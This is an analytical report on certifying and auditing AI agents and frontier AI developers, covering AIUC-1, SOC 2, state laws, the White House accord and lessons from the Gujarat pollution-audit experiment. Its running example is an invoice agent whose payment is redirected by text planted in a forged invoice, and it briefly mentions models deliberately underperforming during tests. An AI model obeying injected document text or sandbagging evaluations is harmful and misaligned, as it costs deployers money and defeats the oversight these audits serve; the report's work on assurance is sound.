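The vendor decides which agent to certify, so a certificate is easily misunderstood. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". He advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the certificate. He also warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.

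In its submission, AIUC argues that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured and controlled an agent properly, and that certification should never imply a guarantee of safety. The toy maker's $5,000 payment limit and its instructions to the agent would need a separate check, even if the vendor had a certificate for the same software.

Some marketing describes certification less carefully. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding professional work. Investors have long read more into a clean audit opinion than auditors promise, and announcements like this one encourage buyers of agents to make the same mistake.

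*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a more precise certificate, which applies to a single version of an agent and a written operating envelope, similar to the operating domain of a self-driving car. The envelope lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold, the relevant regulations and the agent's level of autonomy. The possible verdicts are approved, conditional and rejected. Tuan and Sanyal generate the tests from a structured description of an industry's rules, with at least one case for each rule where the agent should apply it and one where it should detect a violation.

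The paper's pilot generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Tests built from the rules covered 48% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for tests built around typical users. The method's lead over asking a language model to write tests was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two names on a United Nations sanctions list because a badly configured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would have been liable for the error, not the vendor.

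### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

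It makes sense to combine the two schemes because they address different ways of losing the same $4,800. An agent might resist every forged invoice in AIUC's tests, but a thief with a former employee's login could still change the supplier's bank account in the database. The agent would then pay the thief while following its instructions correctly. SOC 2 work on access controls is meant to catch the old login, but it would not normally reveal that a sentence in an invoice can redirect a payment.

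The AICPA also brings AIUC a large profession with an established ethics code. But joining the two schemes does not by itself separate the jobs that AIUC does in its own scheme.

### One company, many roles

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who gathers the evidence | A certification body | An accounting firm | An auditor reviews code, settings and logs; AIUC runs the tests |
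| What the client receives | A certificate from that body | A report with the firm's opinion | A certificate from AIUC |
| Who oversees the assessor | An accreditation body, such as ANAB or UKAS | State licensing boards and the AICPA's peer review | AIUC accredits the auditors |

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which becomes available with certification. The card industry's standards council also writes a standard and qualifies assessors, but it doesn't test, certify or insure shops. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, another critic, who argues that AIUC's structure creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could lose a certificate fee and an insurance customer if it tests strictly, and an auditor who brings in clients if it accredits strictly.

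Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were badly inflated. AIUC-1 auditors also have this conflict of interest, because the vendor chooses and pays them. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told fathomai in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a "pay-for-play business" will always look less than impartial, and that accreditors are there to make everyone follow the rules. AIUC-1's accreditor is also one of the businesses being paid.

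Clients and auditors are also starting to overlap. KPMG has had one of its AI systems certified and is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the AIUC-1 standard. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of a broader assurance relationship with KPMG. If KPMG became an AIUC-1 auditor, AIUC would both accredit the firm and certify its software.

There is a reasonable case for having one company run all the tests. It keeps vendors from shopping around for a lenient tester, as they can for a lenient auditor, and makes results easier to compare. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, complained to fathomai that numbers are hard to compare when every firm invents its own tests, and that clients can't tell which assessors are competent. AIUC at least watches new auditors at work. But these advantages of central testing would remain if somebody else accredited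 the auditors and sold the insurance.

### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The insurance policies go through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers take shares of a risk. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, presents AIUC's exposure to these losses as a change in the usual incentives. There is a good precedent from the 1890s, when American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories because faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings they had insured.

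How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose it earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring an agent whose hidden weakness adds $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid every claim in full, it would lose $150,000 on average by certifying the agent. If it paid 10% of each claim and other insurers paid the rest, the weakness would cost it $20,000 on average, leaving it $30,000 ahead. The other insurers would eventually notice the claims and demand stricter tests or higher prices, but that could take years.

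The argument also applies only to certified agents that AIUC insures and to harm that the policy covers. If an agent leaks customers' private messages and nobody files a claim, AIUC loses no money. An insurer can protect itself with exclusions and a low payout limit, neither of which makes the agent safer.

Insurance gives AIUC a reason to find defects, as warranties do for the English firms that also inspect the new houses they cover. It probably makes AIUC more careful than a certifier that has only fees at stake, but it does not replace an outside check on AIUC. That check could include published figures for the certificates AIUC refuses and the quarterly tests that agents fail.

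### Evidence that certified agents are safer

Buyers would most like to know whether certified agents fail less often than similar uncertified ones, but the announcements from Schellman and Sensiba give no failure rates for either group. AIUC-1 dates from 2025, so few agents can have held a certificate for long, and the case for the scheme is based on its design rather than on results.

A fair comparison of certified and uncertified agents would need many of each. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents cause a serious incident each year and certification halves this to 2%. With 100 agents in each group, researchers would expect four incidents against two, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each group, the difference would be about 2.6 times its standard error. Researchers would also have to account for careful vendors being more likely to seek certification. AIUC's insurance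 claims could eventually supply some of the data, as insurance records did for Waymo.

Publicly documented outside testing of AI agents is still rare. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents and found no information about third-party testing for 23 of them and no published results of internal safety tests for 25. The index relied mainly on public information, so some developers may test privately, but customers can't rely on tests that a developer keeps to itself.

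### Reports without an audit

A published report is no use if nobody did the work behind it. The best-documented recent case is that of BF Borgers, an audit firm the SEC charged with fraud in May 2024 over work that went into more than 1,500 public filings. Staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, and the SEC permanently suspended them from practising before it.

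In March 2026 TechCrunch reported a case closer to AI agents, though it remains an allegation. An anonymous writer claimed that Delve, a start-up that automates SOC 2 and similar work, had fabricated evidence and drafted conclusions that audit firms then signed with little checking. Delve denied misleading customers and said independent auditors issue the final reports.

BF Borgers was subject to inspection by the PCAOB and to a regulator that could shut it down. The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 reports. Instead, other accounting firms review a sample of them through the AICPA's peer review, much as the large audit firms reviewed one another before Enron. An AIUC-1 auditor who did no work would find it harder to hide, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. But AIUC could still miss a fabricated log review unless it checked the logs, and doing that for every client would repeat much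 of the audit.

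## Audits of AI developers: proposals, laws and pledges

The toy maker's invoice agent runs on a language model that the agent's vendor didn't build. An AIUC-1 auditor can read the vendor's code and logs, but can't find out how the model's developer trained it, who could have tampered with it, or whether the developer's staff advised against releasing it. Some researchers and legislators therefore want outside auditors to examine model developers as well.

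### Why audit the developer

Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for auditing AI developers. They argue that many products can depend on one model, so fixing a weakness at the developer improves all of them. They also argue that an audit of a firm that builds on a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

An auditor has to examine the company's computers, security and decision-making as well as the model, because testing the model alone would miss many risks. A model may do well in tests even if the company's security is so poor that thieves could copy it. A company can also cause harm with a model that it uses only internally, where customers and outside researchers never get to try it.

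Developers already test their own models, but the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to release it. Outsiders who rely on published information can't correct for this conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues expect the outsiders' position to get worse, because companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house and withhold details that criminals could use. Future models may also deliberately perform below their ability during tests.

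The paper's best evidence that outside scrutiny works comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test some models before release and have found safety problems that developers then fixed. But both are government bodies, and they tested AI systems, so their results provide little evidence of how well private auditors would examine whole companies.

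A developer that voluntarily pays for a strict audit and delays a release because of it may lose business to a rival that does neither. Brundage and colleagues argue that a good audit could win customers and make insurance easier to get, but they accept that the full benefits depend on most developers taking part.

### What the auditors would examine

The proposal applies to companies that build frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

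- misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack;
- unintended behaviour, which would include an agent paying a forged invoice;
- poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or its users' data;
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

For each risk, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

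Such audits need far more access than a customer has. Depending on the audit, the auditors might examine the model's internals, the training process, computing power use and records of management decisions, and interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

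### Four levels of assurance

The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It calls the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies; the conclusions are mainly about a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, because the auditor sees more internal information and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
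| AAL-3 | Less again, because the auditor verifies more claims directly | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Very little; the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to write ransomware. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and accept the company's word that customers use the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the company's internal test results and ask staff how they decided the model was ready. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditor would have to establish that the company didn't have a less restricted version in use elsewhere and hadn't altered its records.

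AAL-4 is also more ambitious than a financial audit, which can miss forged evidence, as happened at Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues expect some future systems to need the upper two levels, so they want research and trials to make those levels possible.

The paper also proposes a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, although the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

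### Laws in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The table compares the main terms.

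| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has an audit? | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Neither law requires a developer to have one | The companies that signed, by their own promise |
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | A third party with demonstrated competence and access to experts in frontier AI safety | From 2029, only registered auditors may do audits that AB 1405 covers; under SB 813 the state can also designate expert assessors | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" |
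| Who appoints the auditor? | The developer | The client | The company |
| What does the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | SB 813 creates no right of access | The accord doesn't specify |
| Who receives the report? | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send that copy to two state agencies | The client, under AB 1405 | An independent committee of the company's board |

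The duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to few companies. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by what a model can do, so their proposal could cover a company that built a highly capable model with less computation.

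The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one of several ways. One of these is theft by an unsupervised model, so an agent that pays forged invoices could in principle qualify. To exceed $1 billion at $4,800 per invoice, it would have to pay more than 208,000 of them in one incident.

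Each developer must publish a framework describing how it handles ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the developer writes many of the criteria. A company that promised little could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a lot and missed a deadline. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that nobody has the authority to enforce the framework.

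A developer can make auditors work on its premises and stop them from taking notes or copying documents. These restrictions may protect secrets, but they could also make it hard for anyone to review the auditor's work later, the way PCAOB inspectors review audit files.

The Act is unclear about what state officials may read. The emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted report and can ask to see the auditor's report, also redacted. Another provision exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests. The legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the section on audits gives them no clear right to it.

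California has started with rules for the auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). These assessors must have enough technical expertise and be free of the client's control. They may charge market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending assessors for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Designated assessors report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to give it their findings about clients.

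Nobody has to hire a designated assessor. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A cautious developer might pay for an audit just to have that evidence.

AB 1405 adds a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law does not include this restriction. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and their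 clients.

Illinois requires an audit but does not license the auditors. California will register auditors, although it does not require an audit of frontier developers. The two laws could complement each other, because a developer is free to have its Illinois audit done by an assessor that meets California's criteria. Those criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins.

A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The government would then decide which auditors are qualified, but developers would still choose among the licensed firms. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement.

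### The accord and embedded evaluators

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

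The structure is sensible and resembles the three lines of responsibility in a bank, with an outside assessor added. The board committee could shield the assessor from managers who dislike the findings, as audit committees are meant to do under Sarbanes-Oxley. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and it neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could claim to have kept its promise whether it hired an auditor to examine all of its controls or an evaluator to test one model for a week.

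The accord's signatories agreed to meet to develop standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord in its present form probably couldn't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document only if that law or document requires audits at least as strict.

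Two of the signatories had already promised something closer to continuous access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay committing the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this.

An evaluator who works inside the company could see a problem while staff are still debating it, whereas an annual auditor may find only a record of the final decision. In banking, the OCC stations its own examiners inside the largest banks. It had about 65 at JPMorgan in 2012, yet it still failed to follow up the breaches of risk limits there. Those examiners also had a regulator's powers, while an evaluator invited by the company can stay only as long as the company allows. The pledges would be worth more if the developers published the terms, especially who chooses the evaluators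 and whether they can publish findings the company disputes.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment. For most uses that it classes as high-risk, such as scoring people's credit or sorting job applications, the provider checks its own system against the rules and signs a declaration. An outside body normally has to assess a remote biometric identification system if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards. AI in a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, is assessed as part of that approval. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

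The Act has separate rules for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. They have to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but the Act doesn't require an annual outside audit. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also calls for independent external evaluators. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception was realistic for a new field, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to search hard. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

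Britain has concentrated on the quality of the assessors. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) considers three ways to check it. A professional body could certify or register individual assessors, as happens with accountants. A certifier could approve the process an assessor uses, such as a method for testing for bias. Or UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, could accredit whole firms.

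The roadmap favours starting with individuals, because the other two routes need agreed standards that mostly don't exist yet. It promises a group of experts to develop a code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, and £11 million for new assurance methods. Starting with individuals is reasonable, but a well-trained assessor can still work for a firm that is afraid of losing a client. Accrediting firms isn't enough either, as UKAS's oversight of the certifiers involved in Grenfell showed.

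### Are the auditors independent and competent?

Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, says the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then assess them. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like itself, but her description of the accord is correct.

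Illinois has done more, since its law bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. But CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticises the state for having no licence or registry for these auditors and no board to discipline them. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase accountants use for rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules don't explain how to test whether a model can evade its controls.

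A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result does not remove the more ordinary pressure on auditors, which is that the developer can hire someone else next year. Few companies are large enough to fall under the Illinois law. If a specialist auditor's only clients are three of these companies, each paying the same fee, losing one would cost it a third of its income. A large accounting firm could absorb the loss more easily, but it may also sell the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

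There is a case for leaving auditor competence loosely defined for now. Much of the relevant expertise is in small research organisations that have never held an audit licence, and strict entry rules could exclude them in favour of firms with good paperwork and little knowledge of AI. There is little reason to delay rules on independence, because regulators already know from other industries which conflicts of interest cause trouble. Such rules could ban auditors from assessing their own advice or require them to disclose everything else they sell to the developer.

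### Should public bodies do the most sensitive checks?

Stein and colleagues, who compared audit regimes in nine industries, think governments should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They would leave reviews of company governance and security mostly to private auditors under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues prefer a system based on private auditors because governments may lack the staff and speed to do the work alone.

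The division that Stein and colleagues propose seems right for the gravest risks. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, an assessor may need classified information that a government can't give to a private firm. A public tester also has no fee to lose. But it needs staff, and Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds.

Public testers can also come under political pressure. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on federal review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in a draft he had put off signing after industry objected.

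The framework for these reviews was voluntary and confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Some test results should stay secret because they could help an attacker. But unless the government publishes at least an outline of the review procedure, customers can't tell whether a model that passed was examined thoroughly or briefly.

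## Which institutional features transfer to AI agents

The table puts the six established regimes through the questions asked of the invoice agent at the start.

| Regime | What is checked? | Against what? | By whom? | Who pays? | Who checks the assessor? | After a change or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (US) | A year's accounts, and often the controls behind them | Accounting rules | A private audit firm | The company | PCAOB | A new audit each year; corrected accounts; penalties for auditors |
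| Bank models (US) | A model's design, data and results | Bank policy and non-binding guidance | Bank staff who didn't build the model | The bank | Internal audit and government examiners | Monitoring and fresh validation; orders to fix unsafe practices |
| Card payments | Systems that handle card data | PCI DSS | The merchant, or a QSA for the largest | The merchant | The card industry's standards council | Yearly reassessment; forensic investigation; loss of card acceptance |
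| Buildings (England) | Plans and building work | Building Regulations | A council, a private firm or the BSR | The builder or client | The BSR | Change control for tall buildings; enforcement by public bodies |
| Aircraft (US) | The design, the factory and each aircraft | Airworthiness rules | The FAA, and manufacturers' staff acting for it | The government and the manufacturer | The FAA oversees delegated staff; the NTSB and Congress scrutinise the FAA | Amended certificates; compulsory repairs; grounding |
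| Self-driving vehicles (UN rules) | The manufacturer's safety management and how the system drives | A competent and careful human driver | A national authority | Mostly the manufacturer | National governments | Reports from service; recalls; narrower or suspended permits |

In most of these regimes, the party being assessed pays for the assessment. For company accounts, card payments and ordinary buildings, it also chooses the assessor. In all six regimes, someone has the power to act on a bad result. For most AI agents, no one has that power, which limits how useful the other features can be.

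### Accreditation of assessors

Accreditation certifies competence in a known method. For example, an accreditation body can test a laboratory's lead measurements by sending it paint with a known lead content. If the paint contains 90 parts per million and the laboratory reports 60, something is wrong. The test works because everyone agrees on the right answer and on how to obtain it.

There is no agreed method for testing how agents behave. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI assessors make different assumptions about attackers, score results differently and often don't state the pass mark. An accreditation body could still confirm that a firm avoids conflicts of interest, keeps good records and follows its own procedure. But suppose one accredited firm tests the invoice agent with 50 crude forgeries, and another sends it a week of convincing emails from a fake supplier. The two firms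 could reach opposite conclusions without breaking any rules, and their accreditation wouldn't help the toy maker decide which to believe.

Accreditation transfers unchanged to the parts of the work that have settled methods. An assessor can check whether former employees still have logins in much the same way at any company. Penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system with its owner's permission, also has published standards. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities, so a firm could be endorsed for security work but not for testing agent behaviour.

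An accreditation body could judge firms that assess agents' behaviour by how many known faults they find. It might build an agent with 20 planted faults and give it to every applicant. If one firm found 17 and another found 8, buyers would learn more from those results than from a review of each firm's paperwork. The exercise would cover only the kinds of fault the accreditation body had thought of, and it would need new faults each time.

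### Appointment and payment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when the audited party stops choosing and paying its auditor comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees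 ($800), so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900).
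- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

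The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the drop in false reports.

The plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30. A few very dirty plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

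Nearly all of the improvement was at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest reports put the worst polluters at much greater risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

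Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this incentive had its own effect. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

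### How far the result reaches

The colleges could catch an auditor's false reading because they measured the same pollutant at the same place, typically ten days later. An agent that pays one forged invoice in 50 could pass one test and fail the next, even if both testers reported honestly. If the testers' pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might learn to run the same easy tests. Re-checks would still work for plain facts, such as whether an assessor ran the 300 tests it reported.

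Random assignment also needs plenty of suitable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations testing the most capable AI models employ only a few hundred people in total. Many of these organisations concentrate on one risk, such as deception or biological weapons, so a lottery could assign experts in deception to assess biological weapons risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would suit audits of AI developers.

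Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas a software vendor that dislikes its assigned assessor can go without a certificate. Around 30% of plants in Gujarat still submitted no audit report in a typical year, although about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. The regulator was also willing to change. It approved the reforms under study and had members on the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders.

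Separate appointment therefore transfers to AI agents with changes. Illinois will require large developers to have audits, but it has few specialist auditors to assign. Many more accountants and security firms could examine ordinary business agents, but there is no general duty to hire one. A private scheme could start without waiting for a new law. AIUC already accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, so it could assign them to vendors and pay them out of certification fees. Vendors might then leave for a scheme that let them choose their own auditors, unless their customers insisted on AIUC-1.

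### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several sources of funding for audits other than the audited company: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in regulated sectors, an industry levy, or a mixture. They don't recommend any yet because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat study.

Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but mainly for the losses they cover. Ten banks that use the same compliance agent could share the cost of one thorough test, and their interests would be close to the public's. But an eleventh bank might wait for the other ten to pay and then ask to see the report. A levy avoids this by making contributions compulsory. If the levy were 0.1% of revenue, a developer at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law would pay $500,000 a year, and larger developers more.

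Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer matters more than changing who pays. If a fund pays for audits, a developer that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one and send the bill to the fund. Someone else could appoint the auditor even if the developer kept paying a fixed fee.

### When a public body should do the audit

Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes to see when governments do the checks themselves. Eight were American: aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities products, and cyber security at nuclear plants, power networks and government contractors. The ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms. They scored each on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how costly the checks were, how sensitive the evidence was, and how few companies dominated the market.

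Public bodies were most involved where these scores were high, as with aircraft and nuclear cyber security. Private auditors did most of the auditing for radio devices and company accounts, where there was far more to check and mistakes were less likely to be fatal. Stein and colleagues conclude that clients should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

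Under this rule, private assessors suit the invoice agent because the likely losses are moderate, the evidence contains no state secrets, and a public body would struggle to test thousands of business agents. But the tests aren't standardised, so the vendor shouldn't choose the assessor.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the checking in each regime but didn't measure how well it works. They assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit its risks. Some of their measures were also rough, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public concern about a risk. Aircraft rank near the top for public involvement, yet regulators still certified the flawed 737 MAX.

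Their account of how regimes develop may be more useful. In several of the industries, including aviation, public bodies learned from close access to companies, wrote more standardised guidance and later let private auditors take over some of the work. The market for agent certificates has largely developed in the opposite order. Private firms are selling conclusions before any public body has established what makes a good test.

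### Inspection of assessors

Even without a perfect test method, an inspector can discover that an assessor copied last year's file or never opened the logs. This makes inspection one of the easiest features to transfer, and it could start before accreditation becomes very informative.

Testing an agent can also leave a better record than auditing a company. The assessor can save every input, tool request and result, so an inspector can recount the failures instead of relying on a signed form. But the assessor must be allowed to keep these records, and the Illinois law doesn't guarantee that. Repeating a test also requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

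PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's files. The Gujarat colleges went further by checking the answers, and an inspectorate for AI could do the same with a sample of tests. Suppose an assessor invents the results for ten agents and inspectors repeat the tests on a random 20% of all agents. The chance that they examine at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89%. There is tentative evidence from Gujarat that re-checks change behaviour even without the other reforms. Auditors who had recently had a re-check reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where they still worked for the plant.

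The missing part is an inspectorate with legal powers.

### Stated scope and level of assurance

The accountants' vocabulary can be applied to AI agents unchanged, and an assessor could already use ISAE 3000 to assess one. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI audit should list the assumptions behind its findings, which should lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

A harder problem is that "pays invoices safely" still lacks suitable criteria to assess an agent against. Until somebody writes them, often the most a practitioner can honestly offer will be an agreed-upon procedures report. It might record that version 3.2 of the agent, with a $5,000 limit, received 300 forged invoices and requested payment for four. Such a report gives no assurance, but the toy maker could use it.

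### Named duty-holders

Suppose the invoice agent pays the thief because its payment tool checks only the amount. The accounts clerk who started the agent's daily run sees a notice that the agent has paid into a new account and closes the notice. Three weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money.

Four parties could have prevented the theft or made it less likely.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done | What it couldn't do |
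|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training | Train the model to treat text in documents as information, not commands | See the toy maker's supplier records |
| Agent builder | The tools and the connecting program | Make the payment tool reject any account missing from the supplier record | Retrain the model |
| Deployer (the toy maker) | Instructions, permissions and staff procedures | Require a manager's approval for the first payment to any new account | Rewrite the payment tool |
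| User (the clerk) | The daily run and the notices | Telephone the supplier and ask the bank to recall the payment | See why the agent had chosen the account |

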